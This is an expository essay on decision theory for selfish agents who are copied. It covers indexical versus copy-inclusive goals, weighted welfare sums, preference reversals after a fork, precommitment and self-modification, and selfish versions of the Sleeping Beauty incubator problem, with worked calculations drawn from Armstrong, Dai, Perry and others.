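# Why a selfish agent's plans change when it is copied, and whether it should adopt goals its copies share

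## Selfish goals, forks and copies

Decision theory is the study of how an agent (a person, an animal, a machine or anything else that chooses between actions) should choose, given what it wants and believes. Most of the theory assumes that whoever makes a plan will also carry it out. Philosophers have long discussed imaginary cases that break this assumption, in which one person divides into two, and some decision theorists have discussed them too. Before dividing, a selfish agent may hope that its successors will help each other, because it cares how each of them fares. After the division, each successor is a selfish agent in its own right and has no selfish reason to help the other.

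No human has been divided in this way, and intuition is a poor guide to it. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) argues that the human sense of identity evolved because it helps people plan for the long term in a world without duplication or memory erasure, and that we shouldn't expect good intuitions about situations our ancestors never met. Animals that reproduce by cloning are a partial analogy, but clones share genes and not memories. Otherwise, the subject relies on thought experiments and a little algebra.

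### One agent becomes two

Suppose a machine records every detail of a sleeping woman, Nora, takes her body apart, and builds two women from the record, one in a red room and one in a blue room. Both wake with Nora's face, tastes, habits of reasoning and memories up to the moment she fell asleep. Neither has a better claim to be the real Nora. But they are two people as soon as they open their eyes. One sees red walls and the other sees blue, and if one has a toothache, the other doesn't feel it.

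An event like this is a fork, in which one agent becomes two or more agents with the same memories and dispositions. Nora, as she makes her plans the evening before, is the pre-fork agent. The women in the two rooms are copies, though the word doesn't imply here that an original exists somewhere else. All the copies descended from one pre-fork agent form a lineage. Some later cases vary details such as whether the copies live at the same time or know which room they are in when they wake.

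### The same words about a different individual

Nora is selfish in a strict sense. She wants her own life to go well, and other people's lives matter to her only so far as they affect hers. Her goal is "I want what is good for me." The machine reproduces her whole mind, so both women wake up with this goal, word for word. But each now wants good things to happen in her own room, one in the red room and the other in the blue.

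The cause is that words such as "I", "here" and "now" are indexicals, which means that what they refer to depends on who says them, where and when. The philosopher John Perry's survey *Indexicals and Demonstratives* (1997) gives the rule that "I" refers to whoever uses it. Perry imagines someone telling him "You are wrong and I am right about reference" and replying with the same sentence. The sentence has the same meaning both times, but the two speakers' claims cannot both be true.

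Armstrong extends the point from claims to preferences. Two nationalists who live in different countries may both believe in "my country right or wrong" and want opposite things. Replacing "my country" with each country's name makes the difference clear. Selfish copies likewise express their preferences in the same words ("everything to me!"), but each wants the gains for herself.

Nora could avoid the trouble by replacing the pronoun with a name or a description, but then she would no longer be passing on selfishness. Perry explains why the pronoun matters in an earlier paper, *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979). He once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realized that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but only the belief he would have expressed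 as "I am making a mess" made him stop and see to his own cart. Believing that John Perry was making a mess would not have stopped him unless he also believed that he was John Perry, and he would need "I" to express that belief too.

The same is true of goals. Suppose Nora's goal had been "I want what is good for the woman who wakes in the red room." Both copies would inherit it and would have no conflict. The woman in the blue room would hand over whatever she had, and she would not be acting selfishly. Wei Dai, whose 2011 online post *Where do selfish values come from?* is one of the starting points for this subject, made the same distinction when a reader questioned his use of "selfish". He meant caring about a particular individual "that happens to be myself", not just caring about a particular individual. Another participant in that discussion compared a selfish goal to a file offset,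 a number that marks where on a computer's disk some data begins. If you move the whole computer, the number still leads to the same data, but if you copy only the number to a computer with other files, it leads to something else. A fork is like the second case, because the pointer arrives unchanged in a new place.

A selfish goal, also called an indexical goal, refers to its holder and therefore picks out a different individual in each copy. A copy-inclusive goal counts the welfare of every copy in the lineage and ignores outsiders. If Nora's goal had been "what is good for all of us who come from Nora", both women would have woken up wanting the same thing, and they would have agreed about the toothache, the breakfast and everything else. A copy-inclusive goal still refers to its holder, through the word "my" in "what is good for my lineage", so two unrelated lineages could each hold such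 a goal and be at odds, as the nationalists are. This causes no conflict within a lineage, because "my lineage" picks out the same group whichever copy uses it.

An impersonal goal can be stated without reference to who holds it. Armstrong's examples include an agent devoted to increasing the number of paperclips, or to enhancing shareholder value, for whom her own life and pleasure are secondary. Another is an agent who wants the greatest total wellbeing for everyone who exists, herself included. She cares about her copies, but only as she cares about everybody. Forking doesn't change what agents with impersonal goals want, because those goals don't depend on who the agents are.

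### How much the pre-fork agent cares about each copy

Some notation makes the conflict exact. Let u₁ be the welfare of copy 1, a number that measures how well life goes for that copy after the fork, and let u₂ be the same for copy 2. A selfish copy 1 ranks outcomes by u₁ and nothing else, and a selfish copy 2 ranks them by u₂. The pre-fork agent ranks outcomes by a weighted sum:

V = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂

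The weights w₁ and w₂, which are zero or more, represent how much the pre-fork agent cares about each copy. With more than two copies, the sum has a term for each. The objection that nobody can compare two people's welfare has less force here than it does for strangers, because the copies start out with identical tastes. A piece of chocolate is presumably worth as much to one as to the other.

Calling Nora selfish does not determine the weights, so they have to be assumed. In ordinary life a person has a single successor, their slightly older self, so they don't have to divide their selfish concern. Nora has to decide how to divide hers between two women. She might care equally about both, so that w₁ = w₂. She might favour one, say because the machine reuses more of her old body for the woman in the red room. She might also think that the machine would kill her and that both women would be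 strangers, in which case both weights are zero. Armstrong similarly observes that selfishness has no clear definition once copies are involved, and that defining it by psychological resemblance leads to different decisions than defining it by the physical body.

Philosophers dispute which attitude is right. Derek Parfit held that what matters in survival is a psychological relation, which one person can bear to two successors at once, as the lecture notes *What Matters in Survival* explain. Others, including Ernest Sosa and Trenton Merricks, argue that identity itself matters, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*. Philosophers also disagree about whether everyday thinking about self-interest can accommodate one person having two successors. Jacob Ross argues that it cannot, and Noonan rejects his argument in *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics*.

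The cases need only the weaker assumption that the pre-fork agent has some concern for at least two of her successors. Armstrong remarks that it is not obvious that one copy would give up a chocolate so that another could have three. For example, suppose copy 1 has a chocolate that she can either eat or exchange for three chocolates that go to copy 2, and welfare is counted in chocolates. Eating gives u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 0, while giving gives u₁ = 0 and u₂ = 3. Copy 1 is selfish, so she eats the chocolate. The pre-fork agent values eating at w₁ and giving at 3w₂, so she wants copy 1 to give whenever 3w₂ is greater than w₁.

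This condition holds with equal weights, and it still holds if Nora cares twice as much about copy 1 as about copy 2. If she cares four times as much, it fails, and she and copy 1 agree that copy 1 should eat. If w₂ is zero, they agree however many chocolates the exchange would bring, so they can disagree only if Nora puts some weight on copy 2. If Nora cares only about copy 2, she wants copy 1 to give and copy 1 refuses, but this is an ordinary disagreement between a person and a selfish stranger. The conflict is puzzling when both weights are positive, because Nora then disagrees with someone whose welfare she counts, at least in part, as her own.

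Only the ratio of the weights matters in this example, so doubling both would change nothing. This is no longer true when the number of copies is uncertain. An agent who adds up her copies' welfare may then accept different bets from one who averages it, which is why Armstrong treats adding and averaging as separate attitudes.

A preference reversal occurs when the pre-fork agent prefers that a copy do one thing, and the copy prefers another despite knowing nothing new that bears on the matter. Copy 1 does, however, know that she is the woman in the red room, which Nora could not have known about herself the evening before. Nora could have written a full account of the two rooms and the exchange of chocolates, and copy 1 would find nothing in it to correct. She would add only "and I am the one in the red room." Perry gives a similar example of two lost campers who trust the same guidebook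 and agree about which of its sentences are true, but disagree about where they are. Whether copy 1's addition could justify a change of mind is a large part of the dispute over whether the reversal is rational.

### Binding a copy and changing a copy

Decision theorists call an agent dynamically inconsistent when the plan that was best by its earlier preferences is not best by its later ones. They usually judge a plan with uncertain results by its expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If the exchange has only an even chance of working, its expected value to Nora is half of 3w₂, or 1.5w₂. With equal weights, she still wants copy 1 to make the exchange.

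An agent who foresees a reversal can take precautions such as precommitment, a step taken now that makes a later choice unavailable or less attractive without changing the agent's goals. Armstrong mentions public promises, money in escrow, which a third party holds and releases only on agreed conditions, and the sailor tied to the mast at his own request so that he cannot swim to the sirens. Nora could put the chocolate in a box that opens only to make the exchange, though the woman in the red room would still want to eat it.

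The other precaution is self-modification, in which an agent changes its own goals or way of deciding, or those its copies will inherit. Nora might have the machine write "what is good for both of us" where her mind has "what is good for me". The woman in the red room would then make the exchange of her own accord. An ancestor in an argument by Carl Shulman can similarly alter what her copies want. Armstrong lists commitments and rewiring together as ways for an agent to be consistent over time. They differ in these cases because a lock works only for the choices Nora thought of in advance, while a changed goal affects every choice the copy makes.

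Nora needs to take both precautions before she forks. In Armstrong's main example, a woman wakes on Monday and perhaps again on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday. On Sunday she can commit both later selves to a plan, but on Monday she cannot commit her Tuesday self, who would not remember the commitment. Nora's position is similar, although nobody erases her memories. After the fork, the woman in the red room can commit herself but not the woman in the blue room.

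An agent that can modify itself may not keep its goals once it examines them. Goals or decision rules are reflectively stable if an agent who holds them would choose to keep them, judging by those same goals and rules. *Where do selfish values come from?* describes an AI that would judge its decision theory by that same theory, and would modify itself if the theory failed the test. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, study a closely related property mathematically, asking when agents who maximise expected utility will maintain their properties over time. Nora's selfishness looks doubtful by the standard of reflective stability. If she would rather her copies woke with a different goal from hers, then, judged by her own goal, her copies should not share it.

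Copies who reason in the same way about the same situation will tend to reach the same answer, so when both have a choice to make, their choices are linked. Armstrong notes that theorists disagree about whether an agent may take this into account. Under causal decision theory, which counts only what an act brings about, she should ignore the other copy's choice because she does not cause it. Under evidential decision theory, which also counts what an act is evidence for, she should consider it. A selfish copy who accepts the evidential view may therefore have reason to give after all.

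The following cases bear on three questions. Is the change of preference irrational, or is it to be expected when one selfish agent becomes two? If the agent foresees the change before the fork, should she leave her copies free to choose, constrain them, or change what they want? Would lineages whose copies share a goal outcompete lineages whose copies each look after themselves?

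## One unit for me or two for my copy

The simplest example of the reversal comes from an exchange of comments under *Where do selfish values come from?*. One reader argued that selfishness needed no special explanation, because people feel only their own pleasures and pains and so naturally care mostly about those. Wei Dai replied that his post already listed this explanation, and that it led to problems he did not know how to solve.

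Dai's main example of such a problem was a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks you for money. If it lands heads, the predictor pays you a larger sum, but only if you would have handed over the money on tails. An agent who has seen the coin land tails and cares only about what happens to it from then on will refuse to pay. Another reader doubted that the puzzle had a right answer and asked whether Dai had any other objection.

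Dai offered an example that he thought people would more easily accept. An egoist is about to be copied, and one of the copies will choose between (A) one unit of pleasure for itself and (B) two units of pleasure for the other copy. Before the fork, the egoist prefers that the copy choose B. The copy, if it is still an egoist, chooses A. Dai concluded that before the fork, the egoist "would want to self-modify to become some other kind of agent". In counterfactual mugging, the agent pays for the sake of an outcome in which the coin landed the other way, whereas here the copy that gives up pleasure and the copy that gains it both really exist.

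Dai's comment gives no weights, so suppose Nora gives each of her two copies a weight of 0.5, and that the woman in the red room will make the choice. Nora values A at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 and B at 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, so B is twice as good to her. The woman in the red room counts only her own pleasure, so A is worth 1 to her and B is worth nothing.

The woman in the blue room also wants B, but not for Nora's reason. She would still want B if it gave her a tenth of a unit and cost the woman in the red room ten units, a trade Nora would reject. After the fork, nobody ranks the outcomes as Nora did.

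### When the pre-fork agent wants help given

Dai's numbers and the earlier exchange of chocolates are both instances of a general rule. Suppose that helping costs the chooser c units of welfare and gives the other copy g units. Let w_c be the weight that the pre-fork agent puts on the chooser, and w_o the weight she puts on the other copy. Compared with not helping, helping changes V, her weighted sum, by

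w_o g − w_c c

She wants the chooser to help whenever this is positive, which is to say whenever

w_o g > w_c c

A selfish chooser cares only about her own welfare, which helping changes by −c. If c is greater than zero, she refuses, however large g is. So the two of them disagree whenever c is greater than zero and the inequality holds.

With equal weights the inequality reduces to g > c, so any surplus produces a conflict. Nora would want the woman in the red room to give up 1 unit so that the other could have 1.01. If B had offered the other copy only half a unit, Nora would have wanted the woman in the red room to choose A, which she would have done anyway. Nora wants whichever option produces more pleasure in total and does not value giving for its own sake, while a selfish copy wants the pleasure for herself.

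The same rule covers harm. If the woman in the red room can gain c by doing something that makes the other woman lose g, Nora wants her to refrain whenever w_o g > w_c c, but the woman in the red room does it anyway. With more than two copies, the left side becomes a sum with one term for each copy that benefits. Suppose there are ten copies with equal weights, and one of them can give up 1 unit to give 0.2 units to each of the other nine. The total benefit is 1.8 units, so the pre-fork agent wants her to do it, even though each of the others gains less than she loses.

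### When the pre-fork agent favours one copy

Unequal weights can remove the conflict. Suppose Nora puts a weight of 0.8 on the woman in the red room and 0.2 on the woman in the blue room. She values A at 0.8 and B at 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so she wants the woman in the red room to keep the unit for herself, and that woman agrees. The table shows how much Nora values each option in Dai's example under several pairs of weights.

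| Weight on chooser | Weight on other copy | Value of A | Value of B | What Nora wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | B |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | no preference |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | A |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 | B |

With these payoffs, Nora and the chooser disagree whenever more than a third of Nora's concern goes to the other copy. If Nora gives the chooser a weight of 0.8 and the other copy 0.2, they agree only while the other copy would gain no more than four times what the chooser loses. If B offered five units, Nora would value it at 1 and want the woman in the red room to choose it.

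One possible reason for a selfish agent to have such lopsided weights appears in *The Anthropic Trilemma*, an online essay about what someone should expect to experience after being copied. The essay recommends an even split if one version of you will see red and another will see green. It then asks whether a mind that runs redundantly on three processors should count three times as much as a mind that runs on one. Suppose Nora's copies were computer programs, with the chooser running on four machines and the other copy on one. If Nora thought redundant runs counted this way, and cared about future experiences in proportion to how strongly she expected to have them, her weights would be 0.8 and 0.2. The essay assumes that three copies do have three times as much experience, because otherwise a universe large enough to contain at least one copy of anything raises the problem of Boltzmann brains,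 which are minds that form by chance out of disorder. Someone who thinks that four identical runs add up to a single experience would go back to equal weights.

Favouring one copy also makes the conflict worse when the other copy chooses. In the last row of the table, the woman in the blue room chooses. Nora values her keeping the unit at 0.2 and her giving it up at 1.6, but the woman in the blue room is selfish and keeps it. Suppose a fair coin decides which woman chooses. Nora expects 0.5 if both would keep the unit and 1 if both would give it up. Her best plan, worth 1.2, is for the woman in the red room to keep it and the woman in the blue room to give it up. This plan matches what the woman in the red room, whom Nora favours, wants to do, but it conflicts severely with what the woman in the blue room wants to do.

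### When the copies cannot affect each other

In all these examples, one copy's choice changes how well another copy's life goes. The reversal depends on this. Dai doesn't say so in the comment, but it follows from the weighted sum. If the woman in the red room makes a choice that affects only herself, u₂ is the same whatever she does, so w₂u₂ is constant and V varies only with u₁. As long as w₁ is greater than zero, Nora then ranks the options exactly as the woman in the red room does.

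The following example, which is not Dai's either, illustrates the derivation. The red room is cold and the blue room is stuffy, and each has a window that the woman inside can open or shut. The woman in the red room gets 3 units of welfare if her window is shut and 1 if it is open. The woman in the blue room gets 0 if hers is shut and 3 if it is open. With equal weights, Nora's values are:

| Red room | Blue room | Value to Nora |
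|---|---|---|
| shut | open | 3 |
| open | open | 2 |
| shut | shut | 1.5 |
| open | shut | 0.5 |

Nora wants the woman in the red room to shut her window and the woman in the blue room to open hers, and each woman wants the same for her own window. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would change the figures but not the best plan, because Nora's sum is highest when each woman does what is best for herself. Both copies are entirely selfish, and they want and do different things, yet Nora has no reason to interfere with either.

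Now suppose the rooms have no windows, and the woman in the red room has a switch that heats both rooms. With the heating on, each woman fares as she did with her window shut, and with it off, as she did with her window open. Nora expects 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5 units with the heating on and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 with it off, so she wants it off. But the woman in the red room turns it on, because she then gets 3 units instead of 1. Her goal and the welfare figures for each room are the same as before, but her choice now sets the temperature in both rooms. In the terms of the general rule, she loses 2 units by leaving the heating off, and the other woman gains 3.

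A reversal requires both that the copies can affect each other and that their goals differ, as selfish goals do after a fork. In a message to a mailing list, Dai (2002) described a case that meets only the first condition. A and B are copies of a subject S. A's choice decides whether S wins a television or a worse television, and B's choice decides whether S wins a stereo or a television. Dai noted that the copies' decisions interact even though their preferences are the same, so the problem calls for game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The copies might fail to coordinate, but they want the same set of prizes for S, so neither would have a motive to depart from the best combination if S told them beforehand what it was.

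### What the egoist has reason to change

In Dai's example with equal weights, Nora can raise her value from 0.5 to 1 if, before the fork, she turns the chooser into someone who picks B. Suppose the procedure gives both copies a headache that lowers each one's pleasure by k units. Nora will accept it if 1 − k is greater than 0.5, so k must be less than half a unit. After the fork, the woman in the red room would refuse even a painless version, because it would lead her to give up a unit of pleasure and get nothing back. The woman in the blue room would give up as much as two units to have it done to her neighbour.

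Dai's comment does not specify what "other kind of agent" the egoist should become. The obvious candidate is an agent who ranks outcomes by Nora's weighted sum. When the weights are equal, that agent has a copy-inclusive goal.

With unequal weights, to get the plan she wants, Nora has to write the new goal without pronouns, as "0.8 for the woman in the red room and 0.2 for the woman in the blue room". If she wrote "0.8 for me and 0.2 for my copy" into both minds, the woman in the red room would choose as Nora wishes, but the woman in the blue room would read "me" as herself. She would then value keeping the unit at 0.8 and giving at 0.4, and would keep the unit that Nora wanted her to give.

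A 2023 post, *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, lists the conflict first among its open problems, under the claim that indexical values are not reflectively consistent. In updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent follows whichever policy looks best from a standpoint that ignores its later observations. According to the post, UDT "solves" the problem only by assuming that the agent has no indexical values, but humans seem to have them. Its author knew of no definitive solution. The copying example supports the claim about indexical values only for some agents. An agent who expects to become two copies in separate rooms, each with her own window, has nothing to gain from giving up her selfishness before the fork. Any reason for her to do so would have to come from a different kind of case, such as counterfactual mugging.

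### Must an egoist care about both copies?

Selfishness alone does not determine how much weight Nora gives each copy, so she can be selfish without caring about the other copy. But this does not explain why she should care about the woman in the red room and not the woman in the blue room, when both will wake with her mind.

Dai's reader explained selfishness by saying that people care about their own pleasures because those are the only pleasures they feel. This does not give Nora, planning the evening before, a reason to favor one woman over the other. She feels neither woman's pleasure that evening, and she cares about tomorrow because she expects to feel it when it comes. Unless something else sets the women apart, such as one of them having her old body, she has as much reason to expect the blue room as the red one. If she decided instead that neither woman would be her, the conflict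 would disappear, but she would also have no selfish reason to mind if both women woke in agony, and few people who expect to be copied would feel so detached.

Nora also doesn't have to care about the two copies equally. In Dai's example, it is enough that more than a third of her concern goes to the copy who would gain, and the share can be much smaller when the gain is much larger than the loss. If the woman in the red room could give up one unit to bring the woman in the blue room a hundred, Nora wants her to do it as long as more than 1/101 of Nora's concern goes to the woman in the blue room.

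A subtler version of the objection grants that Nora cares about both women, and holds that she may want each of them to be free to act on her own selfishness. Dai's post mentions a related possibility, that people may intrinsically value having a way of making decisions that isn't too alien to them. This can be added to the rule. Let s be the value that Nora places on the chooser's following her own inclination. Nora now wants help given only when

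w_o g > w_c c + s

In Dai's example with equal weights, s would have to be at least 0.5 to remove the conflict, so Nora would have to value the chooser's freedom as much as a whole unit of the chooser's pleasure. For any fixed s, a large enough benefit g to the other copy brings the conflict back. More importantly, the egoist in Dai's example values only her own pleasure, so her s is zero. If she wants the chooser to pick A out of respect for the chooser's selfishness, she values something besides her own pleasure.

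### Does the copy learn something that justifies her choice?

The other early objection is that the woman in the red room knows something Nora did not, namely which copy she is, and that people often have good reason to drop a plan when they learn more. Suppose she instead made an ordinary discovery, that the other woman is under an anaesthetic and will feel nothing, so B would bring no one any pleasure. This would change g from 2 to 0 and give her a good reason to choose A, by Nora's standard as well as her own. Nora would have planned for A if she had known about the anaesthetic.

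Learning "I am the woman in the red room" changes neither c nor g. The chooser must still give up one unit to give the other woman two. Nora could already have had a full account of both rooms, and the only thing anyone could have added is "you will be the woman in the red room, and not the woman in the blue room." If Nora had believed that, she would have put all her weight on the woman in the red room and planned for A, so there would have been no reversal. The discovery does not change how much pleasure there will be, so anyone who thinks it justifies choosing A has to say that it changes how much the other woman's pleasure matters. Whether a rational agent may let a discovery do this is a harder question, which depends on what an agent's later selves owe to its earlier plans.

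The discovery does matter to a selfish copy in another variation on Dai's example. Suppose the two rooms look identical, a coin has already settled which woman will choose, and neither woman knows the result. Each is purely selfish and thinks she has an even chance of being the chooser. She therefore expects 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 units for herself if the chooser keeps the unit, and 0.5 × 2 = 1 if the chooser gives. So both women hope that the chooser will give, though neither cares about the other. Nora, with equal weights, wants the same. Then a voice tells one of them that the choice is hers, and she keeps the unit. In this version both women still agree with Nora after the fork, and the disagreement begins only when one of them finds out which position she is in.

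## Sleeping Beauty in Room 1: a price that changes when she learns which copy she is

In the last variation on Dai's example, both women agreed with Nora until one of them learned that the choice was hers. In a case that Dai put to Armstrong in 2011, a woman also learns her position, but her choice affects only her. The case is a variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem, a standard puzzle about self-locating beliefs, which are beliefs about who or where one is, or what time it is. In the usual version, which Armstrong's paper uses, a woman wakes on Monday, and she wakes again on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday, only if a fair coin lands tails. Philosophers disagree about what probability she should give to heads when she wakes.

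The philosopher Nick Bostrom devised a version without the sleep or the memory loss. In an otherwise empty world, a machine called the incubator tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the incubator creates one woman, in Room 1. If it lands tails, the incubator creates two identical women, one in Room 1 and one in Room 2. The rooms look alike, and a woman in one can't tell whether the other is occupied. Each woman is called "Beauty".

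Nora existed before her copies and could want things for them, but in the incubator's world nobody exists until the coin has landed. In *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, Beluga points out that it therefore makes no sense to ask what price Beauty should have committed herself to before the toss, because her existence depends on it. But once she wakes up, knowing how the incubator works but not which room she is in, she can plan what to do if she turns out to be in Room 1. The conflict is between this plan and what she prefers a moment later, when she knows where she is.

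### Two prices for one ticket

With Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, Beauty can choose without first settling what probability to give heads. She uses the coin's own chance of one half and works out what each policy would bring about, given that identical copies will choose alike. The best policy depends on what she cares about. Under Armstrong's principles, copies with the same preferences carry out the plan that all of them would want. Selfish copies don't have the same preferences, so these principles don't help with them.

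Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic Decision Theory IV*, filled the gap by comparing the selfish woman with one who cares about the average welfare of everyone in her world. Suppose that every woman the incubator creates can pay x for a coupon that is worth £1 if the coin landed tails. A selfish woman who buys it loses x on heads and gains 1 − x on tails. Average welfare changes by the same amounts, because on heads the woman who buys is the only person, and on tails both women buy and each gains 1 − x. Armstrong proposed that the two kinds of women should choose alike because they face the same choices with the same payoffs. The averaging woman will pay up to 50p, so the selfish woman should too.

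Dai asked what would happen if someone told a selfish Beauty that she was in Room 1 and offered her a ticket that pays $1 on heads. Armstrong replied that she would have two prices, one when she plans and one when she acts. While she doesn't know her room, she considers the plan "if I am in Room 1, buy at price x." On heads she is certainly in Room 1, so she gains 1 − x. On tails there is an even chance that she is in Room 2, where she never has to pay, so on average she loses x/2. Each result of the toss has a probability of one half, so the plan is worth

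½(1 − x) + ½(−x/2) = ½ − ¾x

This is positive whenever x is below 2/3, and she would commit herself to buying at any such price. Then she learns that she is in Room 1. On tails she will now certainly be the one who pays, so she counts the whole loss:

½(1 − x) + ½(−x) = ½ − x

She now wants the ticket only if it costs less than 1/2. Armstrong attributed this to the news about the room "not only changing their information, but also changing their utility." Her utility on tails used to be the average of what the two women got, and now it is what the woman in Room 1 gets.

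At a price of 60 cents, the plan has an expected value of five cents (0.5 × 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.05). Once she knows her room, buying has an expected loss of ten cents (0.5 × 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.60 = −0.10). If she has already committed to buying, she will pay up to ten cents to get out of it.

Armstrong acknowledged that a Beauty who breaks her commitments may be open to a money pump, a series of trades that each look good to her but together leave her worse off. For example, a dealer could offer to hold her to the plan for four cents, and she would accept because the plan is worth five. He could then offer to release the woman in Room 1 for nine cents, and she would accept again. She would have paid 13 cents to end up where she started, with no ticket and no commitment. It is disputed whether a loss spread over several copies shows that any of them is irrational, but this woman would have lost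 all 13 cents herself.

### What Beauty should conclude from "I am in Room 1"

Armstrong uses one half as the probability of heads in both calculations, although Beauty learns which copy she is between them. New information usually changes a person's probabilities, and how Beauty should revise hers depends on how probable she thought each position was beforehand. There are two standard rules for assigning those earlier probabilities.

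Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, an observer reasons as if she had been picked at random from all the observers who actually exist, here the women the incubator has created. Heads and tails each keep a probability of one half, and if the coin landed tails, Beauty is equally likely to be in either room. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, she reasons as if she had been picked at random from all the observers who might have existed. A woman could wake up in any of three positions, each equally likely to be filled, so Beauty gives each a probability of one third.

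| Beauty's position | Self-Sampling Assumption | Self-Indication Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Room 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails, Room 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails, Room 2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Halfers give heads a probability of 1/2 when Beauty wakes up, and thirders give it 1/3. Armstrong shows that counting how often guesses are right doesn't settle which probability is correct. If the incubator ran a million times and every woman guessed tails, two thirds of the women would be right, as thirders expect, but the guess would be right in only half of the runs, as halfers expect.

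When Beauty learns that she is in Room 1, she can rule out the last row of the table. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, she should then scale up the probabilities of the other two rows, keeping their ratio the same, so that they add to one. Neither Armstrong nor Dai did the following calculations.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, the remaining probabilities are 1/2 for heads and 1/4 for tails, so Beauty now gives heads a probability of 2/3 and will pay up to 2/3 for the ticket. Before she learned her room, she valued the plan to buy in Room 1 at ½(1 − x) − ¼x = ½ − ¾x, so her highest price was also 2/3. At 60 cents, the plan was worth five cents before she learned her room, and buying is worth 2/3 − 0.60, or nearly seven cents, once she knows she is in Room 1.

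Under the Self-Indication Assumption, the two possibilities that remain when she learns she is in Room 1 each had probability 1/3, so heads and tails are now equally likely and she will pay up to 50 cents. Before she learned her room, the plan was worth ⅓(1 − x) − ⅓x = ⅓ − ⅔x, which reaches zero at the same price. At 60 cents, she expects to lose nearly seven cents when she makes the plan and ten cents when she is in Room 1.

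The thirder and the halfer disagree about the ticket, but neither changes her mind about it. The reason is general. The value of a plan is an average over the positions Beauty might be in:

value of the plan = P(Room 1) × value to her if she is in Room 1 + P(Room 2) × value to her if she is in Room 2

The woman in Room 2 doesn't buy a ticket, so the second term is zero. The plan's value is then a fraction of the value of buying in Room 1 and has the same sign. This holds for any probabilities she starts with, as long as she updates them by Bayes' theorem and cares only about herself throughout.

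Armstrong's selfish Beauty plans as a halfer would but then pays the price a thirder would. When she plans, she halves the loss on tails because, if the coin lands tails, there is an even chance that she is in Room 2. If she believes that, learning that she is in Room 1 should make her think tails less likely, because heads would certainly have put her there and tails only might have. Instead, she stops halving the loss and leaves the probability of tails unchanged. If she had never learned her room and the same ticket on heads had been on offer in both rooms, she would have paid up to 50 cents for it. Learning that she is in Room 1 doesn't raise that price.

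Caring about the average welfare of the women in her world would not explain the drop in her price, because she would go on caring about it in Room 1. She would still count a loss of x to one of two women as x/2 and still pay up to 2/3, as Dai pointed out to Armstrong. If she cared about the women's total welfare, she would count the loss in full both while planning and in Room 1, and would pay up to 1/2 each time. Her price falls only if she averages over both women while she plans and then cares about just one of them, without revising her beliefs.

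This reversal therefore has a different cause from the one in Dai's example of one unit of pleasure or two. In that example, before either woman knows who will choose, each hopes the chooser will give, because she might be the one who gains. Once a woman learns that she is the chooser, she can only lose by giving, so she refuses even if she revises her beliefs perfectly. Beauty only needs to revise her beliefs to keep to her plan.

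Armstrong's Beauty faces a conflict even though the ticket affects only its buyer. Nora could not disagree with a copy about a choice that affected only that copy, because she gave the copy's welfare the same weight whatever happened. When Beauty plans, however, she gives the woman in Room 1 a weight of 1 if the coin landed heads and ½ if it landed tails. After the news, both weights are 1, which makes the ticket look worse.

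### Halfers who do not revise

A third rule would produce both of Armstrong's prices. *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (Conitzer, 2015) discusses halfers who revise their beliefs about the world using only evidence that isn't about their own position. When Beauty learns "I am in Room 1", the part that isn't about her is that somebody is in Room 1, which she already knew. Applied to this case, which is not Conitzer's, the rule keeps the probability of heads at 1/2, so she pays up to 50 cents. Before that, she was willing to pay up to about 67 cents, if she also planned as though tails gave her an even chance of being in either room. Armstrong's Beauty can therefore be described as following a rule for beliefs that some philosophers have held. But the dealer would still collect 13 cents from her, and Conitzer uses another example to argue against the rule.

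Philosophers also argue about the original problem using Dutch books, which are sets of bets that an agent accepts one by one and that together guarantee her a loss. According to *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017), Dutch book arguments about Sleeping Beauty generally favour the thirders, though some philosophers think a halfer can resist them, particularly if she follows evidential decision theory. *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality* (Schwarz, 2025) treats Beauty's memory loss as a limitation that makes ideal reasoning impossible for her, and asks what the next best way to revise her beliefs would be. The incubator's women don't face that difficulty because they have lost no memories. The ticket also doesn't require a choice between halfers and thirders, since Beauty can avoid the reversal by either rule.

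### A hundred strangers and one coin

Dai objected to Armstrong's answer with an example that involves no copies. Someone takes 100 people off the street and tosses a coin. He tells 99 of them how it landed and tells the other person the opposite. You are one of the 100, you are selfish, and you hear "heads". How much would you pay for a ticket that pays $1 on heads?

The intuitive answer is anything under 99 cents, since only one person in 100 hears a falsehood. Dai argued that Armstrong's way of handling selfish agents gives 50 cents. Under that method, the Beauty in Room 1 considers only the women she might still be and leaves the coin at even chances. In the new example, you might still be anyone who heard "heads". If the coin landed heads, there are 99 such people, and if they all buy the ticket at price x, they gain 1 − x on average. If it landed tails, there is only one, and she loses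 x. With even chances, the expected gain is ½(1 − x) − ½x, so you should refuse to pay more than 50 cents. The calculation leaves out the fact that 99 people hear "heads" in one case and only one person hears it in the other.

Before anyone speaks to you, a plan to buy at 60 cents if you hear "heads" is worth 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.195, or 19.5 cents. After you hear "heads", buying is worth −10 cents by the calculation that Dai criticised. The two standard rules agree here because there are 100 people however the coin lands, and both set the most you should pay at 99 cents, before and after you hear it. Selfishness is also easy to define in this case, since you are one ordinary person who wants money for yourself. So if your preference reverses, the copying of minds can't be the cause.

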